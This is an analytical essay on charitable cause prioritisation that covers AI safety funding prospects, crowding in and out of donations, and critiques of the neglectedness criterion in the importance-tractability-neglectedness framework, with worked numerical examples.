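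The money may also never arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would cut the $1.85 billion in the example to $370 million. TNW worries that the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. One of Chen's respondents suggested that funding might be worth much less after such a crash, presumably because progress in AI would have slowed. That seems right if a technical slowdown causes the crash, but not if investors panic while the systems keep improving.

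### Money on the other side

Some resources are used to oppose AI safety efforts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political committee that launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

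Neither adding the two sides' resources together nor subtracting one from the other works. Suppose one side spends A, the other spends B, and the first side's chance of winning is A/(A + B). If A is $10 million and the opponents spend nothing, the first side is certain to win and more money doesn't help. If the opponents also spend $10 million, the first side's chance of winning rises at a rate of 2.5 percentage points per extra million. If they spend $100 million, the rate is 0.8 points. As opposing spending grows, the value of the first side's next dollar therefore rises and then falls. Competing campaigns in moral advocacy could follow the same pattern.

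The same research can advance both AI safety and AI capabilities. A commenter on the academic model argued that almost all dedicated safety work helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream AI research is either neutral or helps capabilities more. The formula counts a capabilities paper as a contribution if part of it helps with safety, even if the rest brings dangerous systems closer.

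### Crowding in and crowding out

A donation can also change what other people give. Crowding in means that it leads them to contribute more to the same cause, and crowding out that it leads them to contribute less. Let v be the marginal return in this cause and u the return on other people's money elsewhere. If a donor's dollar draws in k dollars from elsewhere, each of those dollars gains v − u, so the donor's dollar is worth:

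v + k(v − u)

With v = 4 and u = 1, a dollar that draws in 50 cents is worth 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. If it displaces 50 cents, k is −0.5 and the dollar is worth 2.5. If it displaces a whole dollar, it is worth 1, because the donor has in effect paid for whatever the other person does instead. Crowding in can be harmful if the other money would have done more good elsewhere. If that money would have done 6 units of good per dollar, drawing in 50 cents reduces the value of the donor's dollar from 4 to 3.

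Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that additional funders can help build a more effective coalition behind the field, which amounts to claiming that k is positive. The growth from 400 people to 1,100 in three years fits that claim, but AI also became far more prominent in those years and would have attracted people anyway.

The evidence that early donors draw in new ones is weaker than one might expect. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observes that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Most of the growth in funding came from existing funders giving more, so early donors had apparently not drawn in many large new ones by then. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers launched a fund with a commitment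 of €50 million, according to Manifund, though his foundation had supported AI safety groups since 2023.

A matching offer can appear to crowd in more money than it does. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of AI safety, offered $10 million to the first round of a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, on condition that others gave $10 million. The others included Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which already made AI safety grants. If their money would have gone to similar projects anyway, u is close to v and the match adds almost nothing.

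Halcyon Futures, which helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reports 30 launches and $500 million in follow-on funding. This is better evidence, since these organisations give investors and donors something new to fund, but it doesn't show what those funders would otherwise have done with the money.

Crowding out is easiest to see with staff. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and in November Schmidt's website still listed no successor. When one funder hires from another, the field gains much less than the new funder's headcount suggests. Optimism about the field's growth could similarly crowd out money. The academic model's author worried that people would naively announce victory and discourage others from investing.

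## Whether neglectedness is still a useful guide

After *Against neglectedness* appeared in November 2017, Oesterheld linked to his own post in the comments, noting that it made some of the same points, including the one about threshold problems. Someone replied to him briefly for 80,000 Hours, calling it a good piece. The respondent wrote that the team had thought about many of these issues when it built the framework, but that its web page didn't explain them all clearly.

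A reader later asked which issues 80,000 Hours had dealt with and why it had set aside the rest, and thought its assessments of AI safety and climate change were easy to attack. The respondent left a full answer for a later article or podcast, but had the quick impression that the complications probably narrow the gap between the two causes without reversing their order. 80,000 Hours' overall view had already put them closer together than a naive reading of the framework would.

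So 80,000 Hours did not rank causes by its formula alone. That doesn't show that its ranking is right, because the respondent gave no figures and didn't explain how much each complication matters. The reader's worry that newcomers would put too much confidence in the numbers seems fair, since 80,000 Hours itself held a different view and admitted it hadn't made that view clear.

Todd, in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, recalls that survey respondents in the effective altruism movement typically expected ten times the resources to produce three times the impact. If that pattern continues, the marginal return falls by a factor of 3.3 with each tenfold increase in resources, whereas logarithmic returns would make it fall by a factor of ten. A cause with 1,000 times the budget would then have a marginal return 37 times lower rather than 1,000. The survey concerned the movement's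 own resources, so applying it to whole causes is a stretch.

The calculation also assumes the same returns curve for both causes, but climate change could still come out ahead if the next dollar has better uses there. One forum user had almost no idea how to make progress on AI safety but saw a fairly clear path in climate change. Another pointed out that climate change may need far more work than AI safety, so it's unclear which cause has received the larger share of what it needs. Todd, however, considers the age of the fields a significant reason to favour AI safety, because it is very new and climate change has already accumulated large resources. The order that 80,000 Hours defends is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about tractability that the exchange doesn't address.

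### Why other funders stayed away

A budget is often small because other people chose not to give more, and they may have had good reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that if other funders are well informed and share your values, you can learn almost nothing about the value of the next dollar from the size of a budget.

In an invented example, the marginal return is 100/R in a large cause and 10/R in a small one, where R is the money each receives in millions of dollars. Other funders have $110 million to divide between the two causes. Sensible funders move money towards the higher return until the returns are equal, so they give $100 million to the large cause and $10 million to the small one, and the marginal return in both is 1. The small cause is ten times more neglected, but an extra dollar does no more good there.

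Now suppose the funders value the small cause at only half of what you think it is worth:

| How funders value the small cause | Large cause: money, marginal return | Small cause: money, marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| As you do | $100 million, 1.00 | $10 million, 1.00 |
| At half its worth | $104.8 million, 0.95 | $5.2 million, 1.91 |

By your values, the small cause now has twice the marginal return of the large one, because the funders undervalue it by a factor of two. Its small size doesn't explain the difference, since it was also much smaller than the large cause when the returns were equal. This is an example of Christiano's caring test, and it explains why the post favors looking for disagreements about values over looking for small budgets.

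A defender can answer that nobody uses neglectedness alone. Anyone who knows that the returns are 100/R and 10/R will get the right answer from the ITN formula. But other funders may know something that you don't. If you mistakenly believe that the return is 55/R in both causes, you will see budgets of $100 million and $10 million and conclude that the cause with the smaller budget is ten times better, when the returns at those budgets are equal.

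The post makes the same point with a mathematical model in which the marginal return is (p + u)/R. Here p is your estimate of a cause's importance and tractability combined, u is the true value minus that estimate, and R is the resources already going to the cause. If funding is unrelated to u, neglectedness is a useful guide to marginal returns. If informed funders avoid causes that you have overrated, a small budget is evidence that u is negative.

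If two causes both have a p of 10 and their budgets are 5 and 10, the formula gives marginal returns of 2 and 1. But if u averages −3 among causes with the smaller budget and +3 among those with the larger one, the expected returns are 1.4 and 1.3, so the cause with the smaller budget loses most of its advantage. The derivative version in *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* doesn't solve this, because you still have to know the curve.

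In one real case, nuclear security became more neglected when the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder for years, left the field. Todd suggested that donors look at it, but accepted that tractability was the main counterargument and that MacArthur might have had good reasons to leave. Someone replied that in its last years in the field, the foundation had made a "big bet" on one part of it, weapons-usable nuclear material. If MacArthur left because that bet disappointed, its departure is evidence against that strategy and much weaker evidence against the rest of the field.

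How much a small budget counts against a cause therefore depends on how carefully other funders have examined it. A commenter on the post about marginal impact compared charity with the stock market. A low share price suggests that many experts have examined a company and thought little of it, but a charity may be short of money because almost nobody has examined it.

*Against neglectedness* contains some evidence for this, although it argues for the opposite conclusion. Its author found only four charities that seemed to focus on factory farming in a Wikipedia list of 76 animal charities based in the UK. Most donors to animal charities probably never compared factory farming with the other options. If they had, and had rejected it, its small budget would count against it. One commenter on the essay wrote that people think very differently about choices within a cause and between causes.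 They can take the best opportunities in their own field and still overlook a better field.

The forum debate has since produced a rough way to find causes that others undervalue, which is to look at the edge of your moral concern. If you barely care about shrimp, most people probably don't care about them at all. A commenter added that it matters why shrimp are at the edge. Research may settle doubts about whether they can feel anything, but if you're unsure how much their suffering should count, the low budget may just reflect other people's values, and the caring test applies.

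*Neglectedness is not enough* concludes that the heuristic works only when the reason for neglect is independent of importance and tractability. It adds that the reason should affect how people work on the problem. For instance, publicity may help if donors have never heard of a problem, but it won't do much if they have heard of it and see no way to make progress.

The most detailed reply to the post on marginal impact defends diminishing returns. Its writer makes the usual point that people can take the best opportunities first, and adds that very cheap opportunities run out. There may be chances to save a life for $100, but spending a trillion dollars at that price would save ten billion people, more than are alive. The writer also cites past successes in using neglectedness, and the post's author asks for details.

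These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns, but the post's main argument doesn't depend on rejecting them. In the example with $110 million, returns diminish in both causes and the small one is still no better. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. The respondent agrees that one should seek causes that are neglected for reasons other than their impact, and says that people who use the heuristic do consider those reasons.

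People can also mistake public attention for work on a problem. During the Biden administration, the researcher Carl Shulman thought that people focused on AI risk and pandemics were doing whole categories of work that nobody else was trying. He wanted to see whether media coverage would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself, and whether governments would still prioritise it when it conflicted with other goals. AI safety has since passed that headcount. He thought that even COVID had not ended the neglect of pandemics.

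### Counting the same neglect twice

Scorers can also count neglect twice by letting it affect their scores for importance and tractability. Suppose two causes have budgets of $1 million and $10 million, and the marginal return in each is 10/R, where R is the budget. An extra dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller cause, and the neglectedness score already accounts for all of that difference. But a scorer may reason that hardly anyone has worked on the smaller problem, so easy progress must remain, and triple its tractability score. The smaller cause then looks 30 times better, even though easy progress was already the reason for counting neglectedness. The higher tractability score is correct only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically, or if the smaller problem is easier for some other reason.

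People who measure a problem's importance by the harm it does today can count the same spending twice. Water-borne disease does little harm in the United States, largely because treatment plants already clean the water. Spending on treatment therefore lowers the problem's score for importance, and then lowers its score for neglectedness too.

For example, suppose that untreated water would do 100 units of harm, existing plants prevent 90 of them, and 1% more spending would prevent another 0.1. Measured against the whole problem, scale is 1 unit per percentage point and solvability is 0.1 points, which multiply to the correct 0.1 units. Measured against the remaining 10 units, scale is 0.1 units per point and solvability is 1 point, which also gives 0.1 units. Mistakenly multiplying the scale of the remaining harm by the solvability of the whole problem gives 0.01 units, which is ten times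 too low.

Neglectedness is easy to count twice because people use two versions of the framework. A commenter on saulius's post explained that the informal version is best for ruling causes out, while the formal one compares causes by their scores. In everyday use, a problem is tractable if it's easy to make progress on it now, which already depends on what others have done. Someone who uses that sense of tractability in the formal score will count neglectedness again.

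### Drop it, replace it or use it as a filter

*Against neglectedness* came to favour abandoning neglectedness completely. Its main complaint was that 80,000 Hours had listed the roughly $8 billion a year the US government spent on climate change as one of the arguments against working on the problem. An entrepreneur, the essay argued, wouldn't see a large injection of cash as a reason to stay out of an industry. This comparison is only partly right, because entrepreneurs like customers with money but may well stay out if the money goes to their competitors.

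More recently, a forum user proposed multiplying importance by tractability at the current margin and leaving out neglectedness. This user kept hearing people reject projects as "not neglected" without asking whether they could improve on the existing work. Someone objected that if many think tanks had been about to run polls on AI safety, paying for another poll would have achieved little. Supporters can count this under tractability, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Even without a neglectedness score, people still need to find out what others are doing or plan to do.

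There is a stronger case for dropping neglectedness when people choose careers. In its first comment on the essay, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a cause's effective resources as the square root of the product of funding and talent. If funding quadruples while the number of workers stays the same, each extra worker then adds twice as much to effective resources. If the good done is logarithmic in effective resources, this gain cancels out, and the value of another worker depends only on how many there already are. A growing budget makes another worker less valuable only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that, in its framework, personal fit can differ between causes by up to a factor of 100, enough to offset an equally large difference in neglectedness.

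Following the rule can even leave everybody worse off. Suppose two donors each have a dollar. Each gets 10 units of value from a dollar spent on their own favourite cause, 6 from a dollar spent on climate change by either of them, and nothing from the other's favourite. If both fund their favourites, each gets 10 units, compared with 12 if both fund climate change. But whatever the other does, each gains more by funding their favourite. In *All of sbehmer's Comments + Replies*, sbehmer describes standard effective altruist advice in this kind of situation as free-riding, but doesn't recommend major changes, since nobody knows how hard it would be to get donors to cooperate or how much they would gain.

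A forum post from October 2019 recommends estimating marginal returns directly whenever possible, since that may be quicker than filling in all three ratios of the ITN formula. For example, GiveWell's estimate for malaria nets uses malaria rates in the countries that receive the nets, so it reflects diminishing returns without anyone adding up global spending on malaria.

It is easy to estimate the average return instead of the marginal one, though. One of the post's examples is an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett, who assumes that all the world's economists cost $300 billion over 50 years and compares this with $14 trillion in extra output from China's change of economic strategy. If economists made that change about 4 percentage points more likely, they did as much good per dollar as an anti-poverty programme that returned $1.72 for each dollar. This may show that economics was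 worth paying for, but the figure is an average over the whole profession. It doesn't show what one more economist would achieve, which is what neglectedness was meant to help donors estimate.

Direct estimates can also be extremely uncertain. One commenter estimated that a programme for stunning shrimp before slaughter was between 1/600 and 1,670 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, a roughly millionfold range that depends on how an animal's welfare relates to its number of neurons. Counting the money already spent on shrimp wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about their welfare. In AI safety, where it's hard to say what $1,000 would achieve, another commenter found it easier to estimate the value of solving the problem, the progress from doubling the resources, and the current spending. This is a fair argument for keeping the ITN formula, as long as its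 results aren't presented as more precise than they are.

Even the user who wanted to drop neglectedness thought that it might help when scanning thousands of possible causes. sbehmer disagrees, arguing that if neglectedness predicts marginal impact poorly, it will be no use for initial screening either. But a filter can be much less accurate than a final ranking and still save time. For example, someone might have time to investigate 20 of 1,000 causes, half of which are neglected. If 2% of the neglected causes and 1% of the others are outstanding, 20 random picks would include 0.3 outstanding causes on average, while 20 picks from the neglected half would include 0.4, a decent gain for very little work. But if people used the same filter to rule out causes permanently, they would exclude 5 of the 15 outstanding ones.

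The filter also works badly on very broad categories. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found an opportunity to fund work on protein design that won a Nobel Prize. Another forum post points out that nearly every cause receives less than it should, because charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades. The post recommends comparing a cause with the specific alternatives a donor is considering. There are usually few enough of these that the donor can look at what the money would buy in each case.
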